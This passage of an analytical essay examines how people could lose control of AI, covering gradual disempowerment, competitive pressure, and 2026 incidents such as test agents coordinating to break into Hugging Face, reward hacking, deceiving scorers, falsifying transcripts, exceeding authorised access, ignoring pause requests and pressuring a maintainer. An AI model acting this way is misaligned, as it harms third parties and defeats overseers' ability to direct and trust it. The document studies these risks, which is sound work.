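The second step leaves out other reasons people have for keeping a decision. Parents want to name their child themselves, even if someone else is better at choosing names. A hospital may want a doctor to sign a treatment plan because somebody has to answer for it. People also need to recognise competence and good intentions before they can delegate sensibly. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell from interviews or trial periods which applicants would serve his interests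 and which only appear to. He has good reason to be careful, but he may hire someone anyway because he cannot run the company himself.

The fourth step is the weakest because it considers how many decisions people hand over but not how important they are. A driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still chooses the destination. AI Impacts gives this kind of case as the main counterargument, saying that people do not generally lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. This holds as long as people choose the goals and can judge whether they have been met. A driver who asks the app for somewhere nice to eat has let it choose the destination too. Paul Christiano, in another passage that AI Impacts quotes, expected direct control to become harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including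 management, investment and the design of new machines. People would then have few decisions left through which to exercise control.

The fifth step could be false even if the others are true, since machines might run the world and treat people well, but even then people would have lost control.

### Why institutions respond to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) look at whole societies instead of single decisions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

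Their example for the economy is coffee, which farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply mostly out of self-interest. Customers can pay for it because most of them also earn money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would no longer earn an income from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

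States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse an order. This dependence has given governments a reason to educate their citizens and grant them some rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

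In culture, the need for human hosts has limited harmful ideas. Beliefs that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could persist despite the harm it did to people.

People can lose control without feeling that they have lost anything. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people receive 120. They are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent, so most production now serves someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

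The evidence from oil states supports only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions, in part because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count in states whose officials, police and taxpayers are still mostly human. No state has ever been able to do without people in all three roles, so the historical cases can't show what such a state would do.

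People might instead own the machines and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A government could also tax AI companies and share out the money. That would protect people's incomes, but they would depend on the state while it depended less on them.

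### What competition forces people to do

In this account, people can lose influence without anyone wanting them to. A company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officers may fear one that relies on faster machines. For example, two hypothetical delivery companies each employ people to approve what their agents propose. If one company drops approval, it becomes faster and takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both pay for the agents' mistakes.

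| Annual profit of one company | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps approval | 10 | 4 |
| It drops approval | 14 | 8 |

The company earns more by dropping approval, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore drop it, and each earns 8 instead of 10. If either company then restored approval alone, its profit would fall to 4.

Now suppose the law makes a company that drops human approval pay an average of 5 a year for the harm its agents cause. Dropping approval then earns 9 if the rival keeps it and 3 if the rival drops it, compared with 10 and 4 for keeping it. Both companies therefore keep approval, even though their agents are as capable as before.

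Competition can therefore leave companies without a real choice while their governments still have one. Loss of control is accidental to trained agents as a kind of system, because a change in the law would prevent it. It is closer to necessary in a market where anyone may use such agents and nobody can set common rules. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe for a similar view, that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a time while economic and military competition still limits the overall outcome. They also quote MacInnes and co-workers, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

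The law in the example applies only within one country. A rival in a country without such a law can drop approval and take customers, leaving the law-abiding company with a profit of 4. That company would earn 8 if its own government repealed the law, so it has a reason to lobby for repeal. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of pressure and therefore think limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they believe people can still intervene.

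Their account depends on AI improving until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The table also depends on companies earning more when they drop human approval. If agents make expensive enough mistakes, a company that keeps approval earns more, and competition keeps people in charge.

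### The case that people will stay in charge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think something like this is already happening. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They argue that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

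Their first reason is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, though it was meant to warn doctors before they did so. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

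That second finding also supports the other side. It shows that institutions were slow to adopt modern AI but had let much cruder software influence important decisions about people's lives. Their slowness to adopt a new method therefore doesn't mean they were reluctant to delegate.

Liability is another restraint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors who let a chatbot decide for them would face malpractice claims, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. In an American survey, about 12 percent of doctors asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. A second opinion leaves the decision with the doctor. Regulators can also restore control after a failure. After the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators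 introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

Narayanan expects people's work to move from doing tasks to directing the machines that do them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk, he compares the knowledge worker to a crane operator, who lifts nothing but remains in control. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. Coding agents mainly speed up the writing, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work. He also notes that the number of radiologists has grown, a decade after a prediction that AI would soon replace them.

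Unreliable agents also give people a reason to stay involved. If an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks, and always the same ones, a company can hand those over, but the agent may instead fail unpredictably on any of them. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes consistency and avoiding irreversible failures, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent cannot be general-purpose, used where the stakes are high and left to work alone all at once. He hopes that reliability will improve, which would weaken this reason to stay involved.

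Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it does not determine the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual change, and a society could take forty years to become dependent on machines it cannot direct. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people to use the time well, but their later work gives some reason to doubt that people will. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is mostly about misuse, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They accept that the US government has done little to build it, because the work requires many agencies to cooperate and American policymaking has become slow. A government that struggles to protect hospitals from hackers may also struggle to stop companies from delegating too much to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong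 if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

Narayanan agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on more than their papers' titles suggest. He considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian, even if those systems are perfectly aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democracy. He expects a hard political fight to prevent it, and he disagrees with them mainly about how likely people are to win that fight.

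### Limits on what people hand over

A rule that every AI system must accept shutdown would mainly help against active loss of control. The town council could still lose control passively to a budget system that complied with the rule, because nobody ever orders it to shut down. Addressing passive loss would require limits on what people delegate to AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. Governments could also tax the revenue that AI generates and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. In the delivery example, a subsidy of 5 a year for keeping approval would have the same effect as the liability law. Depending on what the rival does, keeping approval would earn 15 or 9, and dropping it would earn 14 or 8.

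Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A company could employ someone to approve every proposal unread, which would satisfy the rule but leave the decisions with the machine. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure the problem, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. In the town council's case, voters could have used such figures to notice the problem while some officials still understood the accounts.

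They also propose developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with other machines. People would still have to judge whether their delegates served them well, much like the child who must choose someone to run his company.

### Delegation that people can take back

Less control over machines is not always worse. Nyholm questioned complete control over humanlike robots but values other forms of control, such as self-control. Chin and colleagues report that Vacek replied that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. This seems right for ordinary agents. An employer would get little from an employee by dictating every keystroke, but would still need to be able to inspect the work or end the contract.

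How much people delegate at one moment is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have lost. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* recommends semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with people, and ranks agents by whether a human or the system determines what happens, when and how. The ranking does not cover whether people could later regain control of those decisions. If they can, Wheeler's dilemma between wasting a machine and trusting it is much less severe.

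People can take a decision back from a machine only if they notice that something is wrong, have the authority to act, have a working way to stop the machine, and have someone else who can do the job. The last condition can fail without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a hospital with 20 radiologists lets a program read its scans, a quarter of the remaining radiologists leave each year, and the hospital hires no replacements. About 11 remain after two years and 5 after five. The hospital may still be able to cancel the contract at a month's notice, but training a new radiologist takes years.

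Skills can even decline before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon replace. Narayanan describes a similar "dependence spiral" in his own work, in which he loses what little skill he has by using AI for a task he has not mastered. His remedy is to learn a task before using AI for it.

The hospital could do something similar by having its radiologists read one scan in ten without the program. They would stay in practice, and comparing their readings with the program's would reveal some of its mistakes. But the hospital would pay for this every year, including years when the program worked well, and a hospital that competes on price will be tempted to stop unless its rivals have to pay as well.

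## What incidents and experiments show about how control is lost

People can lose control passively, as when a hospital loses its radiologists over five years without anything going wrong. Passive loss of control leaves few incidents to study, so most of the cases that companies and researchers reported in 2026 involve agents that did something nobody had authorised. For each case, one can ask which cause people could have removed to prevent it, and whether that cause is a fault or an inherent feature of such systems.

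Most incidents have several such causes. A fire needs fuel, air and a spark, and removing any one of them prevents it. If a broken socket made the spark, the fire was accidental by the repair test, because replacing the socket doesn't change what kind of building it is. But if the building is full of paper and old wiring, its owner should expect another fire.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in September.

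The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks concerns a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it gives customers. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give this sequence:

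| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent without a file it needed left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for it |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' heavy use of the store made it fail, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased their notes |
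| July 7 to 8 | OpenAI resumed its tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents found login details that other people had exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 to 21 | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which had also gained control of an internal research cluster, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and then the public |

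The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff used an open model on their own computers. Safeguards that block defenders as well as attackers can deprive people of some of the tools they need to regain control.

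OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer.

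OpenAI's scorer did not make this check. The agents could have received full marks by handing in the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. A few withdrew on ethical grounds. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", and treated that as permission, though no agent had the authority to give it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

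The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than that of the break-in, for which Hugging Face has its own log of more than 17,000 events.

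### Which cause would have prevented the attack

| Cause | Evidence that removing it would have helped | Whether people can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model could solve | Most of the tasks that agents discussed were of this kind | Yes in a test, but users also set impossible tasks |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have raised the alarm in time | Yes |
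| No customer safeguards | The usual instructions and software greatly reduced such attacks in later tests | Yes |
| Staff let the June run continue | An investigation might have revealed how the agents were cooperating | Yes |
| Unknown weaknesses in shared software | Agents used them to reach the internet | Each one, once somebody knows about it |
| Training had rewarded cheating | Cheating became more common as training went on | Partly |

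No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Without these impossible tasks, the attack would probably not have happened. But removing them would not have changed how the agents respond to such tasks, and anyone can set one by accident. The agent that left the first note in May was looking for a file it could not reach.

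OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate may be too favourable. An alert also helps only if people act on it. In June, staff had already found agents using the shared store as a message board and decided not to stop the run. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings.

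In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives customers reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have taken part. Seven might have been too few to carry out the attack, because the agents built on one another's discoveries. However, a single agent found the login details and shared them with the rest.

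In early July, OpenAI closed the weakness it had found and erased the message board, but agents had a new board the day after the tests resumed. By July 9 they were reaching the internet through another weakness, which nobody had known about. This resembles Perrow's normal accidents, but it doesn't show that such accidents are inevitable, because the people in charge of the repairs allowed the tests to resume without understanding what the message board meant.

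Training is the hardest cause to remove. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating, probing surrounding systems and sharing data with other agents all increased during training that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original, and the scorer rewarded the copy. Such cheating is known as reward hacking, and rewarding it trains the model to do it more. Willison (2026), a software developer, had suspected early on that training was the explanation. OpenAI has fixed most of the cheats it has found, but it acknowledges that some slip through and that all current frontier models have the problem.

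Training systems with imperfect scorers therefore seems to give them some tendency to cheat. The strength of that tendency and the damage an agent can do by acting on it still depend on developers' choices.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may be rare, but the individual factors are not, since developers want persistent agents and OpenAI deliberately trains models to work together. Agents had also begun leaving one another notes two months earlier, during training unrelated to ExploitGym.

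The UN panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It noted that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The agents were also easier to catch than they might have been. They put great effort into deceiving an automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from humans.

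### Whether the agents went rogue

Fast Company Middle East's *With AI, we're all the sorcerer's apprentice* quotes Steve Stone of the security company SentinelOne, who denied that the model had gone rogue and said "it did what it was supposed to do". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot".

Whether Stone is right depends on what "supposed to" means. The agents broke their instructions, which allowed them to use only the intended weakness. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, but the outside investigators reported that it was clear on this point. But the agents did what their training had prepared them to do, which was to keep looking for anything that might raise their score.

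If ordinary training produced the agents' behaviour, rather than a defect that engineers could look for and repair, other models will probably behave similarly until developers change how they train them. Anthropic and Meta both reported in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

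The word "rogue" is also misleading because it suggests a single agent with its own plan, and hundreds of agents can do serious damage without a common long-term aim. Some agents did drift from their assigned tasks toward gathering access that might help the group, but members of the group also obstructed one another's work, ignored requests to pause and argued about tactics. One asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

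### Tests with access to the real internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute set several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

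Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had given the models internet access on purpose, had switched off the filters that block hacking and had not told the models to stay off the internet. Without internet access, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone. The harm was therefore avoidable by the repair test, but cutting the connection would not have changed what the agents tried to do, and many useful agents need the internet for their work.

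Confusion is another possible cause. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may attack a real person. Axios reported that the institute was not yet sure whether this had happened when it published its findings in August. If the agent was confused, better information about its surroundings might have prevented the attack. But confusion is not necessary for an attack, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that what they were doing was out of bounds.

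The institute said it had never before seen "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person, unprompted", according to Pinsent Masons. Nobody had asked for the deception, so people could not have prevented it by removing a bad instruction.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents with a simpler cause, in which Claude models entered real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test. In a later assessment, which covered four incidents, Anthropic explained that Claude had been acting on a false statement that it was in a simulation without internet access. Correct configuration would have prevented all four. Anthropic also had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

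These incidents all happened in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. They are strong evidence of what agents can do under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how often agents escape human control in office work. The UK institute asked people to interpret its findings "with caution and nuance", The Record reported. But Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that some of the agents took the harmful route even when they had instructions for solving the challenge properly. The behaviour therefore did not require an impossible task.

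### When a rule disappears from the record

The agent in Summer Yue's inbox had apparently lost the order to wait. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested five models for this kind of failure on ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace, such as sorting email or managing a calendar. The models included gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4-flash, and none of the five is among the strongest of late 2026.

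The researchers varied three conditions independently. The task could be urgent or not. The agent's record could contain all its rules, or a summary that left out what it was not allowed to do. And the software could offer a forbidden action that would work, such as cancelling a meeting without permission. A permitted way to do the task was always available. With two versions of each condition there were eight combinations, which the researchers ran five times for each model in six areas of work:

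8 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 1,200 runs

A run counted as a loss of control only if the agent took an unauthorised action that changed something outside itself and nothing stopped the change. Considering a forbidden action did not count, nor did attempting one that the software blocked.

When rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, agents lost control in this sense in 55 percent of runs. Neither condition had much effect alone, nor did urgency. Part of this result follows from the definition, since an agent cannot complete a forbidden action that the software does not offer. The informative comparison is between agents with the full rules and agents without them, when both had the same forbidden action available.

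Ying and colleagues compared runs with and without the full rules in ten new areas of work. Control was lost in 62 percent of the 250 runs without the full rules and in none of the 250 matching runs with them. To check whether shortening the record was harmful in itself, they also tested summaries in four areas. Summaries that kept the rules led to no loss of control, while summaries that omitted them led to it in 87 percent of runs.

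Engineers can repair the fault that caused the failures in this experiment, for example by storing the rules separately and adding them back after every summary. But 250 runs without a failure do not prove that the risk is zero. If the runs were independent and the true risk were 1.2 percent per run, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. An agent with the same risk on each task would have a 70 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks.

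At that rate, an agent would have a 70 percent chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks.

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the operator had lost some control, because communication had failed and the operator's wishes no longer reached the agents. But the agents never broke a rule they could see, and nothing suggests that they would have resisted a correction, so one might also doubt that they were out of control at all.

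The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the relevant rule and broke it. Ying and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because their agents could always finish the task in a permitted way, while many of OpenAI's could not. Keeping the rules in view may be enough when agents can succeed while obeying them, but it was not enough for persistent agents that could succeed only by cheating.

### Evidence of power-seeking

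An agent can break a rule without seeking power or resisting correction. In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for these more serious behaviors in 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They looked for eight properties that could contribute to such behaviors, including self-preservation, deception and the ability to self-copy.

Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed badly on any of these counted as speculative. Overall, they rated loss of control from power-seeking AI "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean the risk is small.

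| Property | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | The most evidence, but mostly from artificial situations |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, learning the wrong goal, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative | The two studies disagree |
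| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it |

None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. The review probably also includes too many striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

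The attack on Hugging Face provides some of the realism these studies lacked. The agents engaged in large-scale reward hacking on real systems and tried to deceive a scorer. They also gathered login details and computer access because these might be useful later, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

The agents did not always try to preserve themselves, however. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs if the result would help the others cheat. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to stop early, but agreed after others urged it on and it reasoned that its own chance of success was already close to zero. An agent pursuing a goal may have a reason to keep running, but it can also have a reason to stop, and here the reason to stop sometimes prevailed.

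None of this directly tested whether the agents would resist being switched off. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the news network Rudaw. If a model resists shutdown because its instructions put finishing the task first, a clearer instruction may be enough to fix the problem. If it resists even after being told that shutdown comes before everything else, its training is more likely to be the cause.

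### How much agents differ

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Differences between the models may explain most of this gap, but it also depends on how many of the 122 runs each model had.

The hundredfold reduction in attacks that OpenAI measured after the Hugging Face incident is clearer evidence, because it came from changing the instructions and the surrounding software, while the agents still ran on deep-learning models. A reduction this large would be hard to explain if frequent attacks were a necessary feature of such systems.

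But a rate a hundred times lower is still not zero. If one agent cheats in half of its runs and another in 1 percent, the second is far safer, though it will still probably cheat at least once in 100 separate tasks.

OpenAI's result therefore shows that developers can make such attacks much rarer, but not that they can eliminate the attacks. One agent may also do better than another only because its model detects the test and behaves better during it. Cheating on a task differs from escaping control, since a user who notices the cheating can usually reject the work.

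### Counting incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, collects reports of AI systems that ignored instructions, lied or bypassed a requirement for human approval. It recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost twice June's total, and more than 1,600 in the year to late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Most incidents did no significant harm, but researchers saw signs of more severe deception in a growing share.

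These figures come only from public posts on X and do not include the number of tasks agents completed without trouble. If agents caused 150 reported incidents in one million tasks in June and 300 in two million in July, reports would double while the risk per task stayed the same. Publicity could also have raised the count, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced incidents in the second half of July. Some people who posted may have misunderstood what their agent did.

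The count also leaves out incidents that nobody posts about. The Decoder reports that the evaluation group METR documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. The UN panel warns that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Some incidents go unnoticed even by the people running the agents. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

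## How laboratories, regulators and scientific panels assess loss of control

A coding agent once wiped an entire live database despite instructions not to change anything. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that this counts as a loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because people easily regained control, it does not count under the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments.

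### What the definitions cover

The EU code defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes this broad, since a user whose agent cheats on a task has already failed to direct it reliably. Under the definition in an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left open the case in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition covers that case by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

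Lawmakers have tended to use broader terms. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would apply the term to a system that acts contrary to its instructions, exceeds its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism.

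Two other definitions come from people who advise governments. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributions from more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries, explicitly includes cases where people passively cede control.

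AI companies describe the risk of losing control in their safety frameworks, some of which Chin and colleagues summarise. Meta is concerned about failing to understand and oversee its systems, and Google DeepMind about models that could undermine human control. xAI lists two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The South Korean company NAVER reviews its models for loss of control whenever their performance improves substantially.

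| Definition | What is lost | Who loses it | Must control be hard to regain? | Active or passive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Control over general-purpose systems | Everyone | Yes | The wording allows both |
| EU code of practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | "Humans" | No | Mainly active, judging by the causes it lists |
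| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compliance with instructions, rules and intended goals | Designers or operators | No | Mainly active |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The ability to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted results | The operator | Yes | Mainly active |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Control over advanced systems | Humans | Yes | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Human control over a model | Humans | Not specified | Active |
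| Meta | The ability to understand and oversee systems | The company | Not specified | Could be either |

The loss of Summer Yue's emails would count as loss of control under the EU code and the Senate bill, but not under the International AI Safety Report. A society that gradually handed its institutions over to machines would count under the Singapore definition, even if the machines obeyed every rule. The EU code leaves unclear whether control is lost when a user cannot stop a model but its developer can.

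Stix and colleagues looked to other industries for a better definition of "loss of control" and found the term used just as inconsistently there. In the nuclear industry, for example, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing container of radioactive material.

### Capability thresholds and tests of behaviour

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that the loss-of-control scenarios experts usually discuss require a system to have capabilities that would let it undermine human control, and to use them. Companies need different tests for these two conditions.

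To test a model's capabilities, a company first works out how the model could cause harm, a step called threat modelling. It then picks an ability that the harm would require, sets a threshold for it, and tests the model. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds the safeguards it has promised or holds the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments". Some companies also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

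Suppose the feared harm is a model copying itself to a computer outside its developers' control. The model would have to gain access to that computer, transfer its weights and start the copy. If it fails at the transfer in every realistic test, it is below the threshold, however strong its tendency to try. The *Singapore Consensus* reports growing evidence of such component abilities but judges that current systems still cannot cause a full loss of control, meaning one with no clear way back. That judgement is compatible with the many smaller losses of control in 2026.

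To test what a model tends to do, researchers place it in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. xAI's framework, for example, measures deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Such tests can miss rare behaviour, because a model with a small risk of misbehaving can still pass a long series of them.

More tests will not solve the problem if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A model may also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta therefore lists awareness of tests and monitors, along with the ability to do AI research autonomously, among the capabilities that could enable loss of control.

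The thresholds depend on companies' judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. A company could set its threshold too high, test competently and still release a dangerous system.

This method treats loss of control as preventable because it assumes that every dangerous ability has an adequate safeguard. It can also work with the opposite view, but only if companies are willing to withhold a model when no safeguard is adequate. Some already restrict the release of models that exceed thresholds the companies have set.

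### Seven warning signs

Intelligence agencies watch for attacks by listing in advance what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving fuel toward a border, and then looking for evidence of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to AI. They separate indicators, the behaviours that might signal a coming loss of control, from indications, the documented cases of such behaviour. Their seven indicators are:

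- scheming, or secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users, manipulating operators, and coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access rights or computing power
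- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drift, the gradual loss of good behaviour while a system is in use

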